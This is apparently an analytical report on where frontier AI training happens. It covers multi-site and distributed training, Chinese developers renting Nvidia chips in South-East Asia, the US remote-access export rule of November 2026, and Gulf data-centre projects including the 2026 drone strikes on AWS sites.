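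In *A Link Budget for Learning*, Reddy (2026) simulated four sites joined to a hub by 1,000 km links to find out how good the fibre has to be. A very small model, trained to completion, needed about 5 bits per number, which roughly agrees with Google's 4-bit result, and could miss 2% of the exchanges with little harm. He also found that the few bits that set the scale for each block of numbers have to arrive perfectly. Errors in one in a million of them wrecked the training of a language model. Engineers can address this with error checking, so it doesn't make long links impractical.

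*Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) notes that nobody knows the exact overhead of split training at frontier scale. Using a simulator, it estimates that the extra computing is trivial unless there are many sites with little memory and bandwidth.

### Linking sites with more fibre

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* instead keeps data-parallel training. It considers a 10-gigawatt training run, which would use about ten times the power of today's largest campuses. No single place in the United States could easily supply that much, so the plan puts data centres beside 23 existing gas power plants between Illinois, Philadelphia and Georgia. Each plant has 300 to 800 MW to spare, and a 4,800 km ring of fibre connects the data centres.

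Ten gigawatts would run about 51,000 racks of Nvidia chips, with a combined peak speed of 2 × 10^22 operations per second. At 30% utilisation, they would perform about 5 × 10^28 operations in 100 days. Epoch AI considers a hypothetical model with 72 trillion weights, trained on 2,000 trillion tokens, and asks how long each exchange between sites can take.

The answer depends on the batch size, the number of tokens the chips process before each update. Epoch AI uses 1.1 billion, because larger batches would add little:

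2,000 trillion tokens ÷ 1.1 billion per batch ≈ 1.8 million updates

100 days ÷ 1.8 million updates ≈ 4.8 seconds per update

To lengthen the run by no more than 5%, each synchronisation has to fit into about 250 milliseconds. The time has two parts, the delay in the fibre and the time to send the data. Epoch AI assumes links of 6 petabits per second (6 Pbps, or 6 million Gbps):

delay: 4,800 km × 5 microseconds ≈ 24 milliseconds

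sending: 72 × 10^12 weights × 16 bits ÷ (6 × 10^15 bits per second) ≈ 190 milliseconds

The total is about 220 milliseconds, just inside the limit. Burying the fibre costs about $53,000 per km and the fibre itself about $6,700 per km, or roughly $290 million for the whole ring. Network switches at the 23 sites add $120 million. The network would cost about $410 million, compared with about $90 billion to build the data centres and $150 billion for the racks.

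The calculation holds up well, but its main uncertainty is the batch size, which Epoch AI extrapolated from much smaller runs. If the useful batch were half as large, an update would take 2.4 seconds and the same 220 milliseconds would add 9% to the length of the run. The added time could also be smaller than estimated, because the plan assumes that chips sit idle during the exchange, and in practice some computation could overlap with it.

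Distance contributes only 24 of the 220 milliseconds, so bandwidth sets the limit. This makes training across an ocean much harder than training across a continent. MAREA, a cable under the Atlantic, has a capacity of 200 terabits per second, a thirtieth of one link in the plan. Sending the gradient of the 72-trillion-weight model over it would take 5.8 seconds, longer than the computation for the whole step. A model with a trillion weights would need only 0.08 seconds, but only if the developer had the entire cable to itself. Decoupled DiLoCo, at 34 Gbps, would need less than a five-thousandth of the cable's capacity.

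### What companies have linked so far

Microsoft has joined its Fairwater campuses in Wisconsin and Atlanta with a dedicated optical network. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* says that large training jobs are outgrowing the power and space of a single facility, and that the company laid over 120,000 new miles of fibre across the United States in a year. The network also connects older AI supercomputers, and Microsoft can use it to move different kinds of work to wherever chips are free. The announcement doesn't report a model that trained on both campuses at once.

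NVIDIA trained Nemotron-4 340B, a model with 340 billion weights, first in one data centre with 3,072 chips and then in two data centres about 1,000 km apart with around 1,500 chips each. It reports that the split run kept over 96% of the original speed. The distance was far beyond the 10 to 100 km that had looked best in one simulation of fibre delay. A frontier run, though, would use at least ten times as many chips.

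Google has gone further in production. Thomas Kurian, who runs Google's cloud business, said Gemini was "trained across multiple sites", according to the web notes *multicluster training*. Epoch AI says Google trained Gemini 2.5 with data parallelism across several buildings close to each other.

Equipment makers expect more training to span several regions. Shilov (2026) reports in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters past single data* that Google, Cisco and Marvell are working on networks that join AI clusters across regions.

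### Why developers still prefer one campus

If a network costs less than 1% of the data centres it joins, developers could be expected to split their runs already. Epoch AI thinks that most would still choose a single large campus if they could get one, for these reasons:

- Every long link is one more thing that can fail during a run.
- Saving progress, scheduling work and keeping sites in step are all harder when the sites are far apart.
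- A developer needs permits and skilled builders in many places, and the fibre between them needs permits of its own.
- A method that works across distant sites also works on one campus, but some methods that need constant communication work only on one campus.

The last reason seems the strongest. A data centre lasts longer than a training method, so a developer that builds scattered sites is betting that future methods will work across them. Current trends favour the bet because reinforcement learning and synthetic data generation are easy to divide among sites, but a new technique could change that.

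The difficulty of getting power is a reason to train across several sites. Requests to connect 200 megawatts or more to the grid take over 55 months, and utilities may prefer smaller customers because they are easier to replace. Even the highest-capacity power lines in the United States carry only 6 to 7 gigawatts over long distances. Epoch AI also cites research that found 76 gigawatts of spare capacity on the American grid if data centres cut their power use for about 22 hours a year. That capacity is scattered, so it suits a developer with many sites.

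Epoch AI expected single sites to grow to about a gigawatt, and companies to link sites for runs of more than 10 gigawatts. So far developers have behaved much as it predicted. In *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026), Meta credits its Muse models to the first phase of Prometheus, its gigawatt-scale cluster in Ohio. Microsoft is combining a very large campus in Wisconsin with a network that joins it to others.

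A run of 10^26 operations needs only about 55 MW, so the best reason to split one is to use idle chips. Douillard and colleagues tested this by adding borrowed chips to a run for part of the time, up to four times the original number. Decoupled DiLoCo finished in 62% of the original time and data-parallel training in 80%. With only a quarter more chips, data-parallel training took longer than it had without them, because the changeover and the longer exchanges took more time than the extra chips saved.

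### Training over the public internet

Small companies and volunteers have gone furthest in dividing up training runs, because they have no large campus. A typical home connection uploads about 60 megabits per second. Epoch AI estimates that plain data-parallel training of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion weights, would take about 5,000 years at that speed.

DiLoCo makes it possible to train one model across several regions. Prime Intellect, an American start-up, used it to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights. The machines trained for about 38 minutes at a time, then spent 7 minutes exchanging updates compressed to 8 bits per value. By December 2025, the largest projects of this kind had used a thousandth as much computing as the largest frontier models. Their computing was growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold at the frontier. If both trends continued,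 they would catch up in five and a half years.

Epoch AI doubts that they will, mainly because they would have to collect so many chips. The largest active network it found, Covenant AI's Templar, had about a three-hundredth of the training speed of one frontier data centre. To estimate what volunteers could reach, it looked at Folding@home, which simulates proteins on donated computers. At its peak, Folding@home could have done about 2 × 10^25 operations in 100 days.

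That is a fifth of the 10^26 operations that Kaplan gives as the upper limit for most of the Claude models released in 2026, so the frontier may be closer than Epoch AI supposed. But splitting a run over many machines wastes computing. Going from one node to eight is like cutting the computing by a factor of 1.5, and Epoch AI's rough extrapolation to 10,000 nodes gives a factor of 6. A network the size of Folding@home would then do the equivalent of about 3 × 10^24 operations, a thirtieth of 10^26. Epoch AI's conclusion that volunteers are unlikely to reach the frontier this decade still looks right, though a company with a few dozen well-connected sites would waste far less computing.

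### National borders and the host state's hold

Some small training runs have used machines in more than one country. Prime Intellect reported that the machines for INTELLECT-1 were on three continents. No frontier developer appears to have announced a run that used machines in more than one country. Google's four regions and Microsoft's linked campuses are all in the United States.

Distance doesn't prevent a developer from training one model across several countries. Paris and Berlin are closer together than the two data centres in NVIDIA's test, and Decoupled DiLoCo could work across an ocean. A developer with several countries to choose from might even prefer to split a run among them, because losing one would then do less damage.

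Suppose a training run uses eight equal learners, each in a different country, and on day 50 of 100 one government shuts off its site. The syncer leaves out the missing learner, and the other seven continue at seven eighths of the original speed. The remaining 50 days of work take about 57, so the run finishes a week late. If the whole run had been in that country, it would have stopped, perhaps for months. The syncer is not much of a weak point, because it runs on ordinary processors and the developer could keep it in its own country.

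Splitting a training run across eight countries weakens one part of a host state's leverage, the threat to interrupt the run. If a state closed its site, the developer would still lose the building and the chips there. The developer would also have to deal with eight governments instead of one, each able to tax or inspect its own site. Splitting looks attractive for a developer that mainly fears sudden closure, but it would do little for one that mainly fears gradual demands.

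Every learner in Decoupled DiLoCo also holds a complete copy of the model, which the syncer keeps refreshing, so a host government that seized one site would have nearly up-to-date weights for the whole model, however small that site's share of the computing. Another approach divides the weights among the machines so that none has to hold the whole model. Pluralis Research has trained a model with 8 billion weights this way, according to Epoch AI, by compressing the traffic between machines as much as 100-fold. A frontier developer would be taking a much bigger technical risk with that method than with DiLoCo.

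Splitting a run across sites also makes it harder for governments to detect. The 55 MW for a run of 10^26 operations would come to about 7 MW at each of eight sites, or 10 MW with the factor of 1.5 for lost efficiency, and a data centre of that size would not stand out. A rule that applies to large training runs can still cover a split run if the developer has to report the total across all sites. A government that looks only for very large sites on its own territory would probably miss it.

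## Chinese developers training in Malaysia and the US rule of November 2026

While American developers look for power, Chinese developers have been short of chips. China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States, but since October 2022 the US government has barred Nvidia from selling its most advanced chips there. Several large Chinese developers responded by training models in Malaysia and nearby countries, where they could legally rent chips they couldn't buy. On 19 November 2026 a new American rule closed most of that route.

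### How the work moved

The most detailed case is small. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that four engineers from a Chinese company had flown from Beijing to Malaysia that March, each with a suitcase of hard drives holding spreadsheets, images and video clips for training a model. The company had rented about 300 servers with Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre, and the engineers planned to train the model there and take it home. At the usual eight chips per server, that is about 2,400 chips. If they were H100s working at 30% of peak speed, they could do about 6 × 10^24 operations in 100 days, a sixteenth of a training run of 10^26 operations.

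The company could have sent the data by cable too, but a transfer that size is slow on an ordinary line and easy to notice. The finished weights were easier to bring home because they take up far less space than the training data. The company could also change countries. It had earlier rented through a subsidiary in Singapore, and it set up a Malaysian company when scrutiny in Singapore increased.

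The big developers did the same on a larger scale. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest models in data centres across South-East Asia, mostly leased from non-Chinese owners. The practice had grown since April 2025, when Washington restricted sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. DeepSeek was an exception and trained in China on Nvidia chips it had stockpiled. Chinese law did not let companies freely send personal data abroad, so they adapted models to Chinese customers' records in China.

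*O país improvável que virou um polo da corrida global da IA* (Satariano and Wu, 2026) describes American and Chinese technology giants investing billions of dollars in enormous Malaysian data centres. Nscale, a British company that rents out computing power, has about $3 billion in leases with Chinese customers, including ByteDance and Tencent, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing deals with Chinese firms* (2026), a summary of another Financial Times report. Tencent is due to get access to 6,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips in Indonesia.

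A GB300 is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100 in 16-bit arithmetic, so Tencent's 6,000 GB300s would match about 15,000 H100s. At 30% utilisation, they could finish a run of 10^26 operations in about eight and a half months. The number of chips that the $3 billion would rent depends on the price. At an assumed $4 an hour per chip, it would rent about 21,000 for four years.

Nobody has published a total for how much training all Chinese developers did abroad. Most of the evidence comes from reporters' anonymous sources, and company records only occasionally confirm part of it. For example, AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026) reports that Singapore filings show an Alibaba subsidiary financed Speedmatrix, a Malaysian company linked to the Singapore cloud provider Megaspeed. It is fairly certain that Chinese developers trained abroad on a large scale, but the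 evidence doesn't show whether this was a tenth or half of their training.

### Why ample electricity did not keep the work at home

Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is a good example of what China can build with its own chips. Epoch AI's November 2026 estimate is 170 MW of IT power and 81,000 H100 equivalents, or about 480 H100 equivalents per megawatt. New Carlisle gets about 790 and Stargate Abilene about 1,240. Huawei would need more than 2,100 MW to match Abilene's computing capacity at Horinger's efficiency.

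China could probably find 2,100 MW for one site more easily than the United States could. Finding the chips would be much harder, since Horinger would need more than twelve times as many. American and allied controls also cover the machines that make advanced chips, which limits how many of them Huawei's suppliers can produce.

Horinger could finish a single run of 10^26 operations in about 48 days at 30% utilisation. But if the final run is about an eighth of all research and development computing, as Denain and Wu found at Z.ai, the total is about 8 × 10^26 operations. That would occupy the whole site for more than a year, and no developer has the site to itself.

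Huawei's chips may also be harder to use for training. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train a new model on them, run into persistent technical problems, and gone back to Nvidia chips for training while keeping Huawei's for inference. Training is more demanding than inference because thousands of chips have to work closely together for weeks, while a chip answering users' questions can often work with only a few others. A Chinese developer short of Nvidia chips therefore has reason to use Huawei's for inference at home and send training abroad.

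Some developers got Nvidia chips by smuggling them. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro and two others with conspiring to divert servers to China through a company in South-East Asia. Prosecutors say the company bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, and that a substantial portion went to China. No court has convicted the defendants. By Epoch AI's rule of $26 billion per gigawatt for servers and networks, $2.5 billion buys enough equipment to use just under 100 MW, more than half of Horinger's power. Developers could legally rent the same chips abroad.

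### Why renting was legal

US export controls covered sending a chip abroad, but not renting it out once it was there. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs the controls, issued an opinion in 2009 that its regulations did not cover providing computing power through the cloud, and reaffirmed this in 2014. The law firm Wiley concludes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* that, until November 2026, a data centre could rent chips to customers in countries to which exporting the same chips required a licence.

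The Biden administration tried a worldwide system instead. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, would have sorted countries into tiers with different licensing requirements for chips. It also added a control on the weights of the most advanced closed models, whose developers do not release them. After protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

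In January 2026, a rule published in the Federal Register (2026) allowed some chips into China, case by case. Among other conditions, shipments of a product to China and Macau could not exceed half the amount shipped to American customers, and buyers had to screen out unauthorised remote users. Later that year, however, the Commerce Department announced that it would enforce licence requirements on companies headquartered in China even when they operated elsewhere, according to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*. A Chinese developer now needed a licence to buy chips for its own data centre in Malaysia, but a Malaysian company could still buy the chips and rent them to that developer.

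Congress was also working on the gap. The Remote Access Security Act would give the Commerce Department explicit power over remote access. The House of Representatives passed it by 369 to 22 in January 2026, but the Senate had not acted by mid-November.

In November, Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive after admitting to an affair with a former executive of Megaspeed. US officials suspect Megaspeed of passing Nvidia chips to China, which the company denies. Chinese developers expected tighter rules and rushed to reserve capacity abroad in the days before the US rule arrived. AsiaOne reports that one major Chinese cloud provider discussed securing overseas chips, and that smaller developers considered approaching suppliers in South-East Asia.

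### How much computing is "significant"

BIS filed the rule on 16 November, and it took effect three days later. It is an interim final rule, so it applies while BIS collects comments until 19 January 2027. Because of an executive order, official American documents of late 2026 use "super intelligence", or SI, where others write AI. In BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), "advanced SI model" means an advanced AI model.

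A data centre comes under the main control if it provides "significant" computing to Chinese customers. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, or TPP. For one chip, the regulations define this as

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's peak speed in trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second. It is doubled because each step counts as two operations. Bit length is the size in bits of the numbers the chip works on. Multiplying by it makes speeds at different bit lengths comparable, since a chip usually handles 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit ones.

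An H100 does about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or 15,824. Then

12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758 H100s

A few hundred of Nvidia's newest chips are enough to reach the threshold. It takes 758 H100s, which would draw about 1.1 MW by the power figures used for New Carlisle, roughly a thousandth of that campus's power. Tencent's planned cluster in Indonesia is at least 20 times the threshold. The 2,400 chips in the Wall Street Journal's case, if they were H100s, were about three times the threshold.

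At 30% utilisation, 758 H100s would need about 14 years to do 10^26 operations, so nobody could train a model of that size on a cluster under the threshold. A cluster just under the threshold could still repeat the training run for DeepSeek's V3 in five or six months. DeepSeek trained V3 in about two months on 2,048 chips with the same TPP as the H100, and the model rivalled leading American models when it came out in December 2024. Fine-tuning a small model on a cluster just under the threshold would take days.

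A developer could try to stay under the threshold by splitting training across many sites. With Decoupled DiLoCo, a Google method in which sites exchange updates only occasionally, 52 sites with 750 H100s each would have enough chips for 10^26 operations in 100 days, before counting the losses from splitting the work. The drafters seem to have anticipated this, because the threshold also applies to linked data centres, which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Sites that constantly refresh copies of one model would probably fit that description. It is less clear whether the threshold would apply if 52 unrelated companies each rented a small cluster to the same customer, and BIS would have trouble detecting such an arrangement.

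### Two licences, and what decides them

The rule has two main controls. The first depends on the customer. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they have "knowledge" that the chips are going to a data centre that will provide significant computing to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. Those countries include China. In export law, knowledge includes being aware that something is very likely, so a seller can't avoid the requirement by not asking.

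The second control now requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there unusually high. Companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if BIS receives the required reports. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, writes that the companies file these reports monthly, but Morrison Foerster's lawyers interpret the rule as requiring whoever exports or transfers the chips to file them.

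The table applies the two controls to new Nvidia chips in a few hypothetical cases. In each case, the data centre's owner buys the chips and the customer rents them.

| Owner and location of the data centre | Customer | Licence needed? |
|---|---|---|
| American company in Malaysia | American developer | No, with reports |
| American company in Malaysia | Chinese developer, above the threshold | Yes, because of the customer |
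| Singaporean company in Malaysia | Malaysian bank | Yes, because of the country |
| British company in Norway | Chinese developer, above the threshold | Yes, because of the customer |
| British company in Norway | Chinese developer, below the threshold | No |

A Chinese developer above the threshold faces the same obstacle in Norway as in Malaysia, even though Norway is not on the list of five countries. BIS applies the first control to data centres "wherever located", which it can do because it asserts jurisdiction over chips made with American technology anywhere in the world, including Nvidia's. In the Wall Street Journal's case, the company switched from Singapore to Malaysia when Singapore became stricter, but that no longer helps. The first control depends on where the customer has its headquarters and where the chip's technology comes from. The location of the building matters only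 for the second control.

Location may still matter, because on its face the rule doesn't seem to stop a Chinese company from renting chips inside the United States. The controls apply to exports, re-exports and transfers within foreign countries, none of which happens when a chip stays in Texas, and BIS refers throughout to overseas data centres. American cloud providers may not want such a customer at the moment, though.

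Commercial recommender systems, which choose what to show people on shopping sites and social media, are exempt from the customer-based control. BIS does not consider them the same kind of threat. The exemption matters to Alibaba and ByteDance, which run some of the world's largest recommender systems. It could be hard to police, because a company can switch the same chips from ranking videos to training a language model within a day.

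### Ninety days, and the weights

A data centre that already provided significant computing to Chinese companies has 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence to continue. Chinese developers could therefore also lose the capacity they rushed to reserve in early November. BIS will review applications case by case, so it could approve many of them or hardly any.

The penalty for existing data centres that don't get a licence is "future export restrictions". BIS can't switch off machines abroad and doesn't threaten to. Few operators would carry on without a licence, even if they had no plans to expand, because they will want newer chips within a few years and BIS can also put them on its trade blacklist.

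The rule also formally abolishes the AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights. That control never had any practical effect. It applied only to closed models trained with 10^26 operations or more, which excluded most of the Claude models released in 2026 and all open-weight models, including many of Alibaba's. But the US government now has no general licence requirement for model weights, so a Chinese developer that completes a training run in Malaysia, with or without a licence, can take the weights back to China.

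A separate part of the rule covers chips that Chinese companies design themselves. Factories that make or package advanced chips must presume that the chips are restricted data-centre chips unless they can show otherwise. BIS has reduced the ways to show this when the designer is in a country that faces a licence requirement. Without this change, a Chinese company that could not rent Nvidia's chips might have found it easier to get a foreign factory to make its own.

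### Malaysia's exposure

Malaysia had made data centres a large part of its economic plans. Mustaffa (2026) reports in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* that data centres and cloud computing accounted for RM123.5 billion (about US$30 billion) of approved investment in the first nine months of 2026, or 35.2% of all investment approved in the country. AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) puts the total since 2021 at nearly US$100 billion.

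The trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said in early November that Malaysia had 117 data centres with a combined maximum demand of about 23,500 MW. That is about 1.5 times the IT power of all the sites that Epoch AI tracks worldwide, so most of it must be power that operators have requested but don't yet use. What happens to the planned sites therefore matters more for Malaysia than what happens to the existing ones.

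One of these plans comes from Aolani, a cloud company founded in Singapore. Xinhua's *Singapore firm plans for up to 500MW AI data center capacity* (2026) reports that it signed letters of intent in October for 500 MW of Malaysian capacity. With the roughly 80 MW it had already committed for 2026, its planned total is up to 580 MW by 2027. Aolani says it will serve large cloud companies and AI firms around the world. Its chips will now need licences unless the customers are American and count as the end users. The Star's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports* (2026) reports that Malaysia has asked Washington to clarify the licensing requirements and the rules on services to third parties.

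Nobody knows how much of the planned capacity depends on Chinese customers. A former manager of a Malaysian project told Mustaffa that up to half of the signed future capacity in South-East Asia "may not happen". He said operators had contracted for large amounts of electricity in advance, sometimes reserving half of it for Chinese clients, because locking in the price was worth more than the penalty for not using the power. If half of the 2026 investment depended on Chinese demand, that half would be about 18% of all the investment Malaysia approved in those nine months. The estimate of one half comes from a single anonymous source and is probably near the upper end of the plausible range. The United States was Malaysia's largest foreign investor, and other people in the industry told Mustaffa that data centres with established e-commerce and social media customers were less exposed.

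The effects began before the rule did. Teoh, in an article published on 13 November, reported that bankers had put about half of the financing deals for new Malaysian data centres on hold. After the rule came out, events moved quickly:

- On 18 November Johari told data centre operators to comply.
- On 24 November BIS blacklisted Megaspeed and six related entities, three of them under Malaysia. The Malaysian government told operators not to host or serve any of them.
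- By 1 December Nvidia had told partners in the region that it was temporarily suspending shipments, according to Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply*.
- On the same day Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim accepted the rule for American companies but rejected limits on other investors, as The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) reports.

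Anwar's position is hard to carry out because Malaysia can't issue US export licences, though it can welcome Chinese investors and refuse to police them for Washington. BIS has also listed possible consequences for countries that tolerate evasion, including import restrictions and a lower status in the export control system.

Indiana's utility took a similar risk with Amazon on a smaller scale. In Malaysia, the Chinese customers rented from someone else and kept their headquarters, staff and model weights in China. They can leave at little cost, but the landowners, utilities and banks can't.

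### Objections to the rule

Some of the criticism is about who wrote the rule. BIS (2026) says in its press release that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan he had never seen a BIS rule that BIS hadn't written. This doesn't change an operator's need for a licence, but it could matter in practice because BIS staff will have to process applications and answer questions about a text that others drafted.

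A more serious objection is to how the rule treats earlier data centres that served Chinese companies remotely. Morrison Foerster's lawyers write that it makes "significant but contestable assertions" about their legal status. Operators had relied on BIS's own opinions from 2009 and 2014. The best defence of the rule is that it regulates what happens to the chips and not the cloud service itself, so it is consistent with those opinions. Wiley's lawyers take roughly this view, writing that the rule narrows the old position without entirely overturning it. This defence is stronger for future shipments than for chips that operators bought and rented out before anyone told them they needed a licence. If the Senate passes the Remote Access Security Act, that would largely settle the question of authority over future rentals.

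Another worry is that the rule will help Huawei. Reuters' *Tencent, Alibaba, ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips after US curbs* (2026) reports, citing four people, that the three companies are moving part of their 2027 budgets for Nvidia chips and computing services to domestic alternatives. Chinese chipmakers will get money and demanding customers, which they need to improve. In the short run, however, they can sell only the chips they can make, which Horinger suggests is a tight limit. The rule will probably slow Chinese developers for a year or two and strengthen their domestic suppliers after that. Which effect is larger depends mostly on how fast Chinese factories can expand, which outsiders have often misjudged.

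Enforcement may be the weakest point. BIS requires data centres to check customers for direct and indirect Chinese ownership, but the company in the Wall Street Journal's case had already rented through local subsidiaries. A licensing officer in Washington sees the documents an operator submits but cannot see which model is running on the servers. Smuggling will also be more profitable now that renting is harder. AsiaOne reports that traders in China began stockpiling restricted Nvidia chips in early November, before BIS had published anything.

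## The Gulf campuses and the strikes on data centres in March 2026

American developers can buy the chips that Chinese developers went to Malaysia to rent, but they have more trouble finding electricity and towns that will accept a data centre. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia have offered to host some of the American developers' computing, and both governments hope to make computing a major export. In March 2026 Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres in the region, and the UAE began to rethink how it should build them.

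### What the Gulf states offer

The Gulf's main attraction for AI developers is energy. *If Compute is the New Oil*, an analysis by the Washington research centre CSIS, points to abundant, cheap power in the Gulf at a time when permits and grid limits are holding up American projects. Brookings also cites subsidies, quick permits and a short wait for power. Gulf sovereign wealth funds invest in AI infrastructure too, which matters to developers that rely on private capital. One government can therefore offer a developer land, electricity and money together.

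The UAE also advertises its location. *UAE, US Presidents attend unveiling of Phase 1* (UAE Embassy, 2025) promises American cloud companies "latency-friendly" services to nearly half the world. Location is probably the least important part of the offer for a frontier developer. A user 3,000 km from the UAE would get an answer perhaps a tenth of a second sooner than from America, and no users are waiting during training.

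Electricity is limited even in the Gulf. Zanon (2026) reports in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* that the campus planned for Abu Dhabi could use power equal to a quarter of the country's current demand.

### Capacity announced and capacity running

President Trump and the UAE's president unveiled that campus in May 2025. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* describes a 5-gigawatt site whose first phase is 1 gigawatt. That phase, Stargate UAE, is a $30 billion project of the Emirati AI company G42 with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. The UAE's national security adviser controls G42.

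In December 2025 more than 5,000 people were working on the site, and the head of the state investor Mubadala said the first 200 MW would be ready in the third quarter of 2026 (The National, 2025). Builders finished the two buildings in early December 2026, and Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* says the site is only now entering commissioning, the testing that comes before normal use. According to Nagraj's *UAE–US AI Campus* (2026), the same developer will soon deliver a separate 100 MW data centre in Ajman, a smaller emirate.

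| Site | Announced | Progress by early December 2026 | Running |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE–US AI Campus, Abu Dhabi | 5,000 MW | 200 MW built and entering tests | 0 |
| DataVolt at NEOM, Saudi Arabia | 1,500 MW | 100 MW under construction | 0 |

The evidence so far doesn't support the promise that data centres can be built quickly in the Gulf. In Abu Dhabi, 200 MW was not yet in service 19 months after the ground-breaking, while New Carlisle in Indiana had about 400 MW running 16 months after land clearing began. The war must explain some of the difference. According to The National's *Stargate UAE progress* (2025), G42 said in October 2025 that it expected to finish the whole gigawatt within three years, and that target is still achievable.

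The two buildings' 200 MW could still power three training runs of 10^26 operations at once, at about 55 MW each. It would also add about a tenth to the 1.9 GW that OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

Humain, Saudi Arabia's main company in this field, belongs to the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund. It plans more than 6 gigawatts of capacity and wants to raise an initial $2.5 billion from investors, according to *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026) in the Saudi business newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah. At Epoch AI's figure of $38 billion per gigawatt, 6 gigawatts would cost about $230 billion, and $2.5 billion would pay for about 66 MW without borrowing. Humain also has a joint venture with AMD and Cisco that aims for up to 1 gigawatt by 2030, starting with 100 MW in 2026 (Hundt, Feldman and colleagues, *Power Generation, Transmission and Distribution 2026*, 2026).

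DataVolt, a private Saudi company, is building a data centre with Humain at NEOM, a development zone on the Red Sea. DataVolt's chief executive, Rajit Nanda, told Martin (2026), in *Saudi Arabian data center firm races to export compute from NEOM*, that the first 100 MW would cost about $1 billion and take 13 months, which would mean October 2027. NEOM's *HUMAIN partners with DataVolt to jointly develop 100MW* (2026), published a week earlier, gives the date as 2028. MEED, a Middle East business publication, reports that the original agreement of February 2025 was for 1.5 gigawatts to be operating by 2028.

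The $1 billion probably doesn't include chips. Epoch AI's rule puts the land, buildings and utility works of a 100 MW site at $1.2 billion, and the servers and networks at another $2.6 billion. Someone will have to supply that equipment. Nanda intends to sell all of the site's computing abroad, and he expects Saudi Arabia to be one of the largest exporters of computing power within eight to ten years, according to Arab News' *Saudi Arabia bets on exporting computing, AI to the world* (2026).

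### What the United States asked for

Nearly all the chips for these sites need American approval, and Washington has used this to extract conditions. Before Trump returned to office, G42 said it was cutting ties with Chinese suppliers and would not deal with any company on the US export control list, according to Transformer. The conditions were informal at that stage.

Trump's approach has been more transactional, according to Powers's *Nvidia in the Gulf* (2026). After dropping the AI Diffusion Rule, his administration negotiated with governments one at a time. The UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in Stargate's data centres in the United States, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). The US approved exports of thousands of chips only in November 2025, six months after the announcement. Wccftech's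 *200MW of US-UAE’s Jointly Planned 5GW AI Campus Is Coming Online Soon* reports that the first batch has arrived.

The Saudi terms are less clear. The two governments signed an AI agreement in 2025 without saying how many chips the kingdom could buy, and Nanda wouldn't discuss it with Martin. He promised not to use Chinese components or technology, and said he expected no trouble getting chips. Since November 2026, a Gulf data centre has also needed a licence if it wants new chips to rent out to Chinese developers on a large scale.

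### The strikes and the outage

On 1 March 2026, a day after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, Iranian drones hit two data centres in the UAE that belonged to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. Another drone landed near an AWS site in Bahrain and damaged it, according to Fortune (2026). Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed responsibility, citing Amazon's support for the US military.

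The strikes damaged the buildings and cut their power, and water from the fire-suppression systems caused more damage. Kahn (2026) reports that banking and payment services in the region went down.

AWS divides each of its regions into availability zones, groups of data centres far enough apart that a fire or power cut in one should not disable another. Customers keep copies in more than one zone. The attack disabled two of the UAE region's three zones at once. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that this is why the usual model of redundancy failed. The third zone kept running, but some of its services depended on the other two and were also affected, according to AWS's notice in Securiti's *Major Service Disruption*.

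Capacity's *AWS Bahrain outage linked to drone activity* (2026) reports that drones disrupted the Bahrain region again later in March. At the end of April, 37 services in the UAE were still listed as disrupted, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months*, and Amazon had stopped billing customers there. By early May, Amazon had waived an estimated $150 million in charges, according to daily.dev. That is less than half a per cent of what AWS now earns in a quarter, so Amazon could easily absorb it.

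In mid-September Amazon said it could not restore anything stored only in one of the UAE zones, according to a notice quoted by Haranas (2026) in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*. The Bahrain region was effectively offline. Amazon was replacing the damaged infrastructure and promised another update "in the coming months".

### What moved and what could not

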